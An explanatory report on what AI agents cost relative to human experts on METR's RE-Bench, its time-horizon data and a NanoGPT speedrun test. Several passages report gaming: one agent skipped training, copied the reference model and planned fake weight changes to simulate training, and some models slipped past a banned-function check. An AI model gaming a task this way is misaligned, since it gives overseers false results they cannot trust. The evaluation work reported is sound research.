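# What AI agents and human experts cost on RE-Bench

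## The 2024 comparison and the price of an attempt

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is a set of seven machine-learning problems released in November 2024 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for abilities that could lead to catastrophe. By the end of 2024, METR's main concern was AI that automates AI research, since a system that is good at improving AI might improve itself and gain other abilities quickly. METR gave the same seven problems to human experts and to language model agents to see how close such a system was. The agents were OpenAI's o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each working inside a program that let it execute commands and see the results. The experts did better when both sides had plenty of time, but they cost about fifteen times as much per attempt.

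### The seven tasks

Each task gives the participant working code and a measurement of it to improve. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes described the tasks as optimisation or prediction problems with a twist, so that nobody can do well by reproducing a standard tutorial. One task is to build a language model that uses no division or exponentiation, which rules out several of the usual components.

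*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rule for each of the seven tasks. Two are scored on speed, three on loss (a model's error in predicting text, so lower is better), and two on a model's success rate in conversation or on programming problems.

Optimize a Kernel is one of the speed tasks. A kernel is a low-level program for a graphics processor, or GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The participant writes a kernel that computes the running total of a function, and the raw score is the logarithm of the time the kernel takes on 10<sup>11</sup> random inputs. Because of the logarithm, cutting the time from eight seconds to four improves the score as much as cutting it from four to two.

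The Scaling Law Experiment is based on a regular problem for AI companies, which must use small training runs to find good settings for their largest ones because those are too expensive to repeat. The participant must choose the network width and number of training steps for a model that will use 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, but can only run experiments that use less than 10<sup>16</sup>, a fiftieth as many. The score is the loss achieved with the chosen settings plus the error in the participant's forecast of that loss.

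Some tasks are measured in seconds and others in loss, so METR converts every raw score to a common scale. Neev Parikh, who co-authored the benchmark, explained the conversion to Nathan Labenz in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The starting code scores 0, and a reference solution written by the task's designer, usually over several days, scores 1. Participants can score above 1, and some did. The first gains are deliberately easy, so that even a weak attempt earns some score, and later gains are much harder. A score of 0.6 therefore takes much less than 60% of the effort needed to match the reference solution.

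### The human baseline

METR gave its experts eight hours and told them to score as high as possible. They could browse the internet and use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this may have raised their scores. The comparison is therefore between an agent working alone and a person who could use a 2024 chatbot.

There were 71 of these attempts, according to AI CERTs' *AI insights from 2024 benchmark launch*, a secondary article from a company that sells professional certificates. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that the experts came from METR's professional network, leading doctoral programmes and METR's own hiring process, where candidates for engineering jobs tried a task after passing earlier rounds. Most people did one task, which METR chose to suit their experience. The strongest results came mainly from the professional network, which included engineers with experience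 at leading AI companies. Parikh thought that the best people in the world would do considerably better, but METR could not get them. They would also have cost more, which would change any ratio of human to agent prices.

### Hours, dollars and best-of-k

METR gave people and agents equal time rather than equal budgets, and Parikh's reason was simplicity. A proper comparison by cost would let each side choose how to split its budget between labour and computing, and the best split would differ for agents because their labour is cheap. Testing that with human participants would have taken many more sessions, which are expensive.

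An agent with eight hours can make one long attempt, or it can make sixteen half-hour attempts, each from a clean start, and submit the one that scored highest. The second approach is called best-of-k, where k is the number of independent attempts. If a single attempt reaches a target with probability p, at least one of k attempts reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 81% over sixteen attempts.

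The agents of 2024 gained a lot from starting afresh. They often had a working improvement within 15 minutes and then kept repeating an approach that had already failed. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that sixteen fresh starts beat one eight-hour run for every model. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in half-hour attempts and o1-preview in two-hour ones.

For time budgets beyond eight hours, METR treated the human results in the same way. It drew random groups from the people who had tried a task, took the best score in each group and averaged those scores over many draws. "Thirty-two hours" of human work on RE-Bench therefore means the best score among four people who each worked for eight hours.

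Taking the best of many attempts is legitimate here because of two features of the tasks. Participants can usually run the scoring program whenever they like, so an agent with sixteen candidate solutions knows which one to submit. The work also takes place in a self-contained environment that METR can wipe and restart, so a bad attempt does no lasting damage. In the Scaling Law Experiment, however, the true score stays hidden until the end, so Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the average of all attempts on that task and the best of sixteen on the others. In much real research, there is no score to check or the experiment is too expensive to run sixteen times, so cheap repeated attempts help much less.

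### The price of an attempt

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. An eight-hour agent run used an average of 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens and cost $123, according to figures from METR's paper that Labenz read out on The Cognitive Revolution. There were almost sixty times as many input tokens as output tokens because the model processes its earlier commands and their results again before each new step.

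The episode transcript gives the experts' pay as $855, which needs correcting. Labenz immediately calls the ratio 15 to 1, but $855 is only seven times an agent run's $123. The AI CERTs article gives the pay as $1,855, which fits the ratio and comes to about $232 an hour for an expert, against $15 for an agent. The article also says that 25 agent runs cost less than one expert session, but by its own figures 25 runs cost $3,075, and an expert's pay would cover only 15.

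These sums cover tokens for the agents and pay for the experts. They leave out GPU rental, which both needed, as well as the cost of recruiting the experts, anything the experts paid for their own AI subscriptions, and the engineers' time spent building the agents. METR has received model access and tokens from AI companies, so the $123 may be a market price rather than what METR actually paid.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of checking results, which would add mostly to the agents' total. In a task about speeding up a training script, one agent skipped the training, copied the finished reference model into place and planned small random changes to its weights to simulate training. Parikh thought a manual review would expose this at once, but such a review takes a person's time. Kwa and colleagues also mention models getting around the ban on certain functions so indirectly that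 the automatic check misses it, though they found that this made no meaningful difference to their results.

### From attempts to successes

A cheap attempt that fails is not a bargain. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose dividing the cost of an attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, R:

cost per success = C / R

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, it takes 1/R tries on average to get one success. If R is zero, the cost is infinite, which is correct for a model that cannot do the task.

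RE-Bench has no natural line between success and failure, but METR drew one later, when it used the tasks to estimate the length of job that agents can handle. The pass mark for each task is the average score of the human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached it in 11% of runs, Kwa and colleagues report. At $123 a run, that gives

$123 / 0.11 ≈ $1,118 per success,

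or about nine runs for each one that passes. The agent is still cheaper than an expert at $1,855, but the fifteenfold gap has shrunk to a factor of 1.7.

This calculation is illustrative because it combines an average cost from the 2024 experiment with a success rate from METR's later tests, which used a different set-up. The database that supplies the latest scores below reports that the same model passed in 9.2% of runs. Using that rate instead raises the result to about $1,336.

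The human cost also needs correcting, which shifts the comparison in the other direction. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds. That is reasonable for the exam-style questions they study but not for RE-Bench, where the pass mark is an average of human scores, so many human attempts fall below it. If half of all human attempts did, an expert success would cost $3,710 and the agent's advantage would again exceed three to one.

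The 11% pass rate is also an average over seven very different tasks. In the extreme case where every pass came from a single task, the agent would succeed on that task about 77% of the time, at about $160 per success, and would never succeed on the other six. Paying for more attempts helps only on tasks the agent can sometimes complete, and the overall pass rate doesn't show which tasks those are.

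### Small budgets and large ones

AI CERTs reports that the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agents when each had 32 hours. The experts made little progress in the first two hours because they spent most of that time reading the code and looking up methods. That preparation helped them later, around the time the agents had finished trying their first ideas.

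At eight hours, the agents ranked somewhere between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts. The exception was the kernel task, where o1-preview produced a faster solution than any human participant, although METR staff later beat it by combining ideas from several entries.

All of these comparisons give agents and humans equal time, but their costs differ greatly. Thirty-two human hours cost $7,420 in pay, while 32 agent hours cost $492 in tokens. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz and Parikh agreed that agents with 64 hours came fairly close to what people achieved in eight, though people were still somewhat ahead. The tokens for those 64 hours cost about half as much as paying an expert for eight.

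GPU rental changes the cost comparison, because every extra attempt uses the machines again. Labenz suggested a price of $2 an hour for an H100, the GPU that RE-Bench uses, and the tasks that need the most GPUs use six. On those assumptions, the costs are as follows.

| | Pay or tokens | GPU rental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, 8 hours | $1,855 | $96 | $1,951 |
| Agent, 8 hours | $123 | $96 | $219 |
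| Agent, 64 hours | $984 | $768 | $1,752 |

One attempt by the agent still costs a ninth as much as one by a human expert, but for similar scores the agent saves only about a tenth. These figures are the worst case for the agents, since several tasks need only one or two GPUs and one needs none. Parikh also observed that the agents left their GPUs idle much of the time, so a better-organised agent could rent them for fewer hours.

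In a 2026 post, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher Joel Becker gives the most direct reply to the claim that people win at large budgets. METR's researchers had expected the agents' scores to level off quickly with more attempts, because the models of the time made such clumsy mistakes. The curve did seem to flatten between 12 and 20 attempts, but it kept rising once more data came in. Becker concludes that many benchmarks understate AI systems by stopping them too early, and that the test should continue until performance levels off or the agent has spent more than a person would. He concedes that a single long attempt does level off, but a simple program can avoid this by launching fresh attempts and keeping the best. Such a program is easy to write for RE-Bench because the scores are visible. Becker adds that comparing total economic cost would make agents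 look even better.

Counting only token costs, the agents' lower price must help them against the experts, but how much depends on how scores rise with added time. METR plotted its results so that each step along the axis doubles the time, and a straight line on such a chart means that each doubling adds the same amount to the score. Going from 15 attempts to 30 therefore adds no more than going from one to two. One reader objected in the comments that taking the best of k attempts should bring logarithmic returns at most, and probably worse. A fifteenfold price advantage pays for just under four doublings. In 2024, that was enough to bring the agents from well behind one expert to about level, if the line held a little past the 64 hours that METR charted. It would not have been enough to match the best of four experts.

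### Scores since 2024

Later models have needed fewer attempts. In November 2025, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro sixteen two-hour attempts at each of five RE-Bench tasks and found that its overall score was still substantially below the level that would have raised an alert. Google was watching for the ability to automate any of its AI research teams at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". That definition includes cost, but the test, like METR's, fixes the hours rather than the spending.

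Scores then rose fast. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a database drawn from METR's published run logs, lists the share of single runs that reach the pass mark. In July 2026, it listed GPT-5 at 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%. These are single-run pass rates, not normalised scores or best-of-k results. The sample may be small, since the exact figure for Opus 4.6, 0.9744, is what 38 passes in 39 runs would give. The database also lists OpenAI's o3 at 19%, while Kwa and colleagues report 40%. A disagreement of that size would not change the position of Opus 4.6, which reaches the average expert's score in nearly every run. Stronger models have come out since, and RE-Bench pass rates have almost no room left to show further improvement.

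With a pass rate that high, the cost per success is almost the same as the cost of one attempt. The figure of $123 is not a reliable estimate of that cost for newer models, because their prices differ and they may use far more tokens in eight hours. A run by Opus 4.6 could cost up to about $1,807 in tokens before its successes cost more than those of an expert who is paid $1,855 and always succeeds.

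## Cost in METR's time-horizon data, 2025 to early 2026

In 2025 METR combined the RE-Bench problems with 163 other tasks, most of them shorter, to estimate how long a task each model can handle. The tasks take people from a second to 30 hours, so the data can be used to check whether agents stay cheap on longer tasks. People who have studied the data disagree on whether they do.

### From run logs to a time horizon

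A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. To measure it, Kwa and colleagues had skilled people attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had to rely on researchers' estimates. The RE-Bench problems all count as eight hours. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as either a success or a failure. The last step fits a curve to each model's results:

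p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)<sup>β</sup>.

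Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of five implies a β of about 0.86. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then pass 80% of 24-minute tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Successes on tasks far longer than the horizon matter a good deal for the argument about cost.

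The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days. Growth since then has been faster. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, after METR corrected a fitting error that had put it at 14.5 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR added that model to its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, with a warning that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

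### What a success costs

Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the average annual pay of an L4 Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. At that rate, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. A person would cost $287 for a two-hour task, so most successful runs on such a task would have cost less than $29. Kwa and colleagues concluded that developers could spend much more on running the models and still compete with people on price.

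In this comparison, the agents' cost is the cost of inference. Experiment compute matters less here than on RE-Bench alone, because most of the other tasks need no GPU. The whole study used about 2,000 GPU-hours for the RE-Bench machines and the equivalent of 50,000 for running the models.

Failed runs are a bigger omission. If failures cost as much as successes, an agent working at its 50% horizon spends twice the price of a run for each success, so 10% of the human price becomes 20%. At four times the horizon, with the β of 0.86, it needs more than four runs per success. The cost of a failure probably depends on how the model fails. In a sample of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed (12 of 31 runs), which uses up tokens. The later model o1 was more likely to give up too soon (16 of 32), which is cheap.

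METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer who can't tell beforehand which tasks GPT-5 will always fail will pay for many failed attempts at them.

The human figures also leave out failed attempts. METR set each task's length from successful human attempts only, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues think many of those failures came from their own payment scheme, which made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. If so, an employer would see fewer failures, but still some. It is therefore unclear whether counting only successes favors AI agents or humans on the longest tasks.

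### The choice of human

The price of human work also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues timed both maintainers and outside contractors on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the four issues they attempted. One small fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

At $143.61 an hour, that fix cost $12 from the maintainer and $194 from the contractor. An agent that did it for a tenth of the contractor's price would charge $19 and lose to the maintainer. Across the four issues, a cost ratio of 10% against contractors becomes roughly 50% to 180% against maintainers. (The cost ratio is an agent's inference cost on a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it.)

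Four issues is a small sample, and the gap between contractors' and maintainers' times should be smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, which its staff designed to need little background knowledge. But the models' success rates on these issues fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The models failed in essentially every run on one of the easiest issues for maintainers, adding comments to ten files. METR now advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

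Checking an attempted fix took a maintainer 3.5 minutes on average, or about $8 of paid time. That adds little to the cost of a day's work but is substantial for a five-minute repair, although maintainers generally judged easy issues more quickly.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Kwa and colleagues pooled the successes of many models, so their 80% figure can't show whether newer models cost more than older ones. The philosopher Toby Ord examined that question in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). If horizons triple each year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, agents continue to cost the same fraction of what humans cost. If costs grow faster than horizons, METR's trend increasingly shows what agents can do at any price, and the affordable uses come later.

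To separate the two cases, Ord defines an hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are how long the task takes a human, regardless of how fast the agent works. Ord took the task's cost from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon rises with spending on tokens. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs agents until they stop improving and sometimes far beyond that point.

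Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. If an agent costs r dollars an hour, then a horizon of h hours costs C = r × h, and so log h = log C − log r. Every constant hourly cost is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord finds the leftmost such line that touches its curve. The point where they touch is the model's *sweet spot*, its lowest hourly cost. Up to there, a 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and after it by less. (Ord also calls this the point where diminishing marginal returns begin. Strictly, those begin a little earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average return peaks.)

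Past the sweet spot, the curve flattens. Ord marks a *saturation point* where its slope has fallen to a tenth, meaning 10% more money buys only 1% more horizon. He admits that a tenth is arbitrary, but some cutoff is necessary because the curves have no sharp corner.

The human rate on the chart is about $120 an hour. xAI's Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot and $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. Its spending per task therefore rises about 25-fold, from $10 to $240, while the horizon rises less than threefold. o3 costs $40 an hour at its sweet spot. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, it costs $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate.

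Ord found that models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that real-world use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The high figures, which puzzled Ord, come mostly from OpenAI's models. METR had estimated the costs of GPT-5 and o3 from those of o1, an expensive older model, so he suspected that the true costs could be several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. A later METR chart of token counts, which avoids the price problem, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. Ord also had few models to work with and did not plot hourly cost against release date, which is necessary to support a claim about change over time.

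### Larger tasks and higher spending

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in February 2026 with *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which separates two reasons for rising costs. A model may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it may be using more compute for each unit of human work. Only the second reason brings the cost of agents closer to that of people.

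Greenblatt expects an agent's spending to grow in proportion to the size of the task at first, as a person's does, until the task becomes too hard and extra money achieves little. With a better model, spending stays proportional up to larger tasks, so the agent costs more at its new time horizon, but the ratio of its cost to a person's is unchanged. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably owed more to heavy spending. The charts in his post use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of progress took place.

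Ord's hourly cost is already divided by the size of the task, so it doesn't rise merely because tasks get larger. The distinction alone therefore doesn't refute him. In the comments, Ord pointed out that a new model's curve can lie above the old model's everywhere and still have a more expensive sweet spot, even per hour.

Greenblatt's stronger objection was to the chart. METR had run each agent once with a large budget, then estimated its performance at smaller budgets by counting every unfinished run as a failure. An agent that expects to have $100 may explore for a long time before submitting anything, as GPT-5 did, so stopping it at $5 is weak evidence of what it could do with only $5 from the start. Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best performance available at each budget. In a July 2026 guide to such measures, METR (2026) makes the same point, that runs cut short are comparable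 to runs with separate budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later.

### A cost ratio near 3%

A 2026 LessWrong post, inspired by Greenblatt's ideas, reanalyzes METR's individual runs. For each model, it estimates the token cost of successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% horizon and divides that by the human cost of the same task. The ratio is typically about 3% for current frontier models, with no upward trend from one model to the next.

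The reanalysis also estimates the length of tasks agents can complete when a company caps spending at a set fraction of the human cost. It multiplies the probability that an agent passes a task of a given length by the probability that a passing run costs less than the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months from 2024 onwards, both with no cap and with caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human cost. The lowest cap is about $4 for each hour of human work.

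These results differ greatly from Ord's. For example, GPT-5's median cost for a success on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but on Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 per task before its horizon reaches that range. The results differ because the budget is a cap on every task, while the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, including those much longer than the horizon.

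Suppose an agent spends $1 on a task for every hour the task takes a human. It passes half of all two-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and its horizon is two hours. A cap of $2 per task turns its eight-hour successes into failures, which lowers the fitted curve and puts the horizon below two hours. The agent needs a cap of $8 to return to a two-hour horizon. Dividing $8 by two gives $4 per human hour, although no task cost more than $1 per human hour.

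Raising the cap above $10 lengthened GPT-5's horizon mainly through successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. The reanalysis puts the exaggeration at nine to 64 times, depending on the model. A constant exaggeration would leave Ord's trend unchanged, but with only a few models on the chart, a spread that wide could easily create a trend or hide one. Differences in prices also explain some of the disagreement. With the reanalysis's prices, Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, compared with $120 and $350 on the original chart.

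### How far the 3% can be trusted

The reanalysis has its own selection problem. Two tasks that take a person four hours may need very different numbers of tokens, and an agent is more likely to finish the cheaper one. The cost ratio of successful runs falls as tasks get longer, probably because of this selection rather than greater efficiency on long tasks. Selection has less effect at the task length where models succeed 80% of the time, since most runs are included. The ratios there are still well below 1 and show no upward trend, although o1 and o1-preview are unusually expensive.

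Including failed runs raises the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but changes little for most other models. Even then, the median measures cost per attempt, and cost per success is higher. At the 50% horizon, 3% per run becomes 6% per success if failures cost the same as successes, and 18% if they cost five times as much. Agents are still much cheaper than contractors in both cases. Against a maintainer who works 5 to 18 times faster, however, 6% becomes 30% to 108%, so the saving could disappear on the jobs that maintainers know best.

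The prices are estimates too. METR's data gives only the total number of tokens for a run, so the reanalysis assumes an even split and applies the simple average of the input and output prices. The eight-hour RE-Bench runs of 2024 used 29 million input tokens and only half a million output tokens. At Anthropic's own prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3 and $15 per million, such a run costs about $95, while the simple average gives $266. The reanalysis takes its prices from the marketplace OpenRouter, which charges double for that model, and this would bring the estimate to $531. The estimates did roughly match the few runs with recorded costs, so most runs are presumably closer to an even split. For runs that do consist mostly of input tokens, the true cost ratio is even lower than the estimate. Changes in the mix of tokens between model generations could still distort the trend, and so could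 METR's use of different agent programs for different models.

Tight cost caps also exclude some models entirely, so the three-month doubling at 1/32 of the human cost describes only the models cheap enough to qualify. That group is the right one for someone who wants to know what affordable agents can do, but it may not always include the most capable model available at the time.

The reanalysis is the better guide to the trend because it measures the cost of actual tasks and covers more models. The lack of an upward trend is better supported than the 3% figure, which depends on the choice of human and on how failed runs are treated. Ord's curves are still good evidence that the last part of a model's horizon is expensive to reach by spending alone.

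When an agent costs much less than a human, there is room to spend more on it, but the gain may be modest. Greenblatt suggests that for tasks with easily checked results, an eightfold increase in inference might double the horizon. Raising spending from 3% of the human cost to 100% is a 33-fold increase, which at that rate would lengthen the horizon a little more than threefold. With the horizon doubling every three months, new models achieve the same gain in about five months.

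## Counting experiments as well as tokens, mid-2026

A cost ratio of 3% describes tasks that an agent finishes, but much AI research is open-ended. A team that wants to make a training program faster can always spend more, so it needs to know how much progress each extra thousand dollars will buy. The price of an attempt doesn't measure that. On RE-Bench, agents were far cheaper than people per attempt and did better on small budgets, but they did worse on large ones.

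Token prices also leave out the cost of experiments. An agent working on a hard training problem has to train models to test its ideas, and that computing can cost more than the agent itself. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that counts both costs and tried it on a public competition.

### Where the curves cross

Let s<sub>A</sub>(x) be the score an agent reaches with x dollars, and s<sub>H</sub>(x) the score a person reaches with the same money. Ideally, x covers every cost, including wages, tokens and GPU time. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the person:

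expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s<sub>A</sub>(x) ≥ s<sub>H</sub>(x)

Agents are more cost-effective than human experts at budgets below the horizon, but less so above it. If agents are more cost-effective at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score.

A sensible buyer would stop paying the agent well before the horizon. Suppose a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500, while an agent achieves the first 1% for $1,000 but needs another $2,000 for the next 0.2%. At $3,000, both have made the program 1.2% faster, so the horizon is $3,000. But the agent's last $2,000 bought progress that the person would have made for $500. Switching to the person after the first $1,000 would achieve the same 1.2% for $1,500, half of what either would cost alone.

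The cost saved is therefore a separate measure:

cost saved = the maximum over x of [s<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(s<sub>A</sub>(x)) − x]

Here s<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup> converts a score into the amount a person would need to reach it. The saving peaks where one more dollar would raise the score equally whether spent on the agent or the person. This peak is close to the horizon only when the agent makes nearly all its gains right away. METR thinks the saving is a somewhat better measure of an agent's worth, but reports the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

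### The apple-picking model

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it might seem that two runs would give twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why they don't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach every apple. The share of apples still on the tree is

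λe<sup>−(h + a)</sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−h</sup>

where λ is the share within the robot's reach. The quantity h is the money spent on people multiplied by the rate at which a dollar of their work finds apples, and a is the same for agents. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

For example, an agent might be able to reach only 30% of the apples but find them ten times as fast per dollar as a person, who would pick 63% of the whole tree for $10,000. The agent starts well ahead, but once each has spent about $3,430, both have picked 29% of the tree, so that amount is the horizon. Another $3,430 gets the person 21 more percentage points but the agent less than one, because it has already picked almost everything it can reach.

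The cheapest plan is to spend about $1,350 on the agent first and everything after that on the person. The agent's share of the work would have cost about $2,510 in human pay, so this saves roughly $1,160, a third of the horizon.

The model also implies that an agent's horizon depends on who worked on the problem before it. Earlier human work uses up easy and hard improvements alike, so the comparison between agents and humans doesn't change. Earlier agent work uses up the easier improvements, so the next agent of the same ability looks worse. A more capable agent can still make progress by finding harder improvements.

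The model assumes that people search at random. In practice, a person who knows what agents are good at can search elsewhere, and Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how much this would change their results. They also treat progress as depending only on thinking and leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

### What a 1% speedup costs a person

METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, setting 82 successive records. The speedrun resembles research at AI companies more than most benchmarks do. Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), came out of the speedrun, and developers have used it to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2.

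To draw the human curve, METR had to estimate what these improvements had cost. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They remembered spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% speedup, or about 14.5 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours. The model estimated 10 hours per 1%, but it had underestimated the hours for the six records that METR could check, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost about $2,400, which METR rounded up to $2,500.

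The estimate is rough. One of the six records took five hours and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over the year, which the estimate leaves out. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR says that it has probably underestimated the human effort. It is more confident that the effort needed for a 1% gain was stable, since it was about the same when training lasted three minutes as when it lasted one and a half.

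The $2,500 also excludes GPU costs, which are included in the agents' bills, but this matters little. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, or about $300 a record, compared with some $3,600 of labour. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and they mostly tried ideas on a single GPU.

### Six agents with $10,000 each

METR gave six models the code from record 78, set in March 2026, whose training run took 85.56 seconds. Each agent worked alone for up to five days and could spend about $10,000 on tokens and GPUs combined. It could time its solutions any number of times. If it tried to stop early, the program running it prompted it to continue.

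Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The table gives the confirmed speedups and the horizons under three assumptions about human cost. METR's main assumption is $2,500.

| Model | Confirmed speedup | Horizon if 1% costs $1,000 | Horizon if 1% costs $2,500 | Horizon if 1% costs $10,000 |
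|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |
| Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |

The other two models also had positive horizons, and the lower was $600. All of these amounts are much smaller than the $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people had put into the speedrun by April 2026.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer, who said the project would accept about 70% of the ideas, but these account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could have produced for about $2,250 and $1,250. Letting either agent spend the full $10,000 would have cost several times as much.

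The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of feeding data to the GPUs, which gained about 0.4%. The agent found it by studying the timings in its own logs. Opus 4.8's best idea was to shorten the training schedule and give the last stage a larger share of it, which gained 0.6% to 0.8%. The maintainer rejected changes that depended too closely on the exact target loss. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which was acceptable but unlikely to help with other models.

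The apple-picking model would predict this. Cunningham and Shetty describe two earlier AI contributions to the speedrun, which gained about 1.2% and 0.9% through standard programming techniques. By comparison, Muon cut the training time by 21%.

### Most of the money went on experiments

Experiments made up roughly 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens would have captured about 10% to 30% of what the agents spent. Cheaper tokens therefore save less than they appear to. Anthropic cut the token prices of its top models by 20% in November 2026, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A cut of that size would reduce the total cost of these runs by only 2% to 6%.

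The share is high partly because of METR's set-up, which kept 32 H100s available to each agent throughout. At $2 an hour per GPU, keeping that many for five days would cost $7,680. METR considers the set-up inefficient and expects that a better one would cost much less. People managed with far fewer experiments, so the 70% to 90% share doesn't apply to AI research in general.

A cheaper set-up would barely change the horizons, though. Opus 4.8 ended with a gain of about 1.5%, which a person could match for $3,750, so its horizon can't exceed that amount unless it finds more improvements, however little its experiments cost. The saving depends much more on the cost of the set-up. It is zero by definition at the $3,300 horizon, but if Opus 4.8 had made the same progress for a fifth of the money, it would have saved about $2,640. The horizon could therefore leave out most of the benefit to an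 AI company with efficient tools.

### How far the horizons can be trusted

The assumed human cost affects the calculation more than anything else. Raising it from $1,000 to $10,000 lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two best models. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the agent's spending limit, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money. If human effort is underestimated, as METR suspects, the true horizons are longer than the main figures. The size of the agents' gains doesn't depend on the assumed human cost, and a confirmed speedup of 1% to 1.5% is better evidence than any of the dollar amounts.

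Agents may also have seen the answers. When METR first tried starting them from record 12, set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 proposed applying "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs. The models showed no knowledge of records after 78 when METR asked about them.

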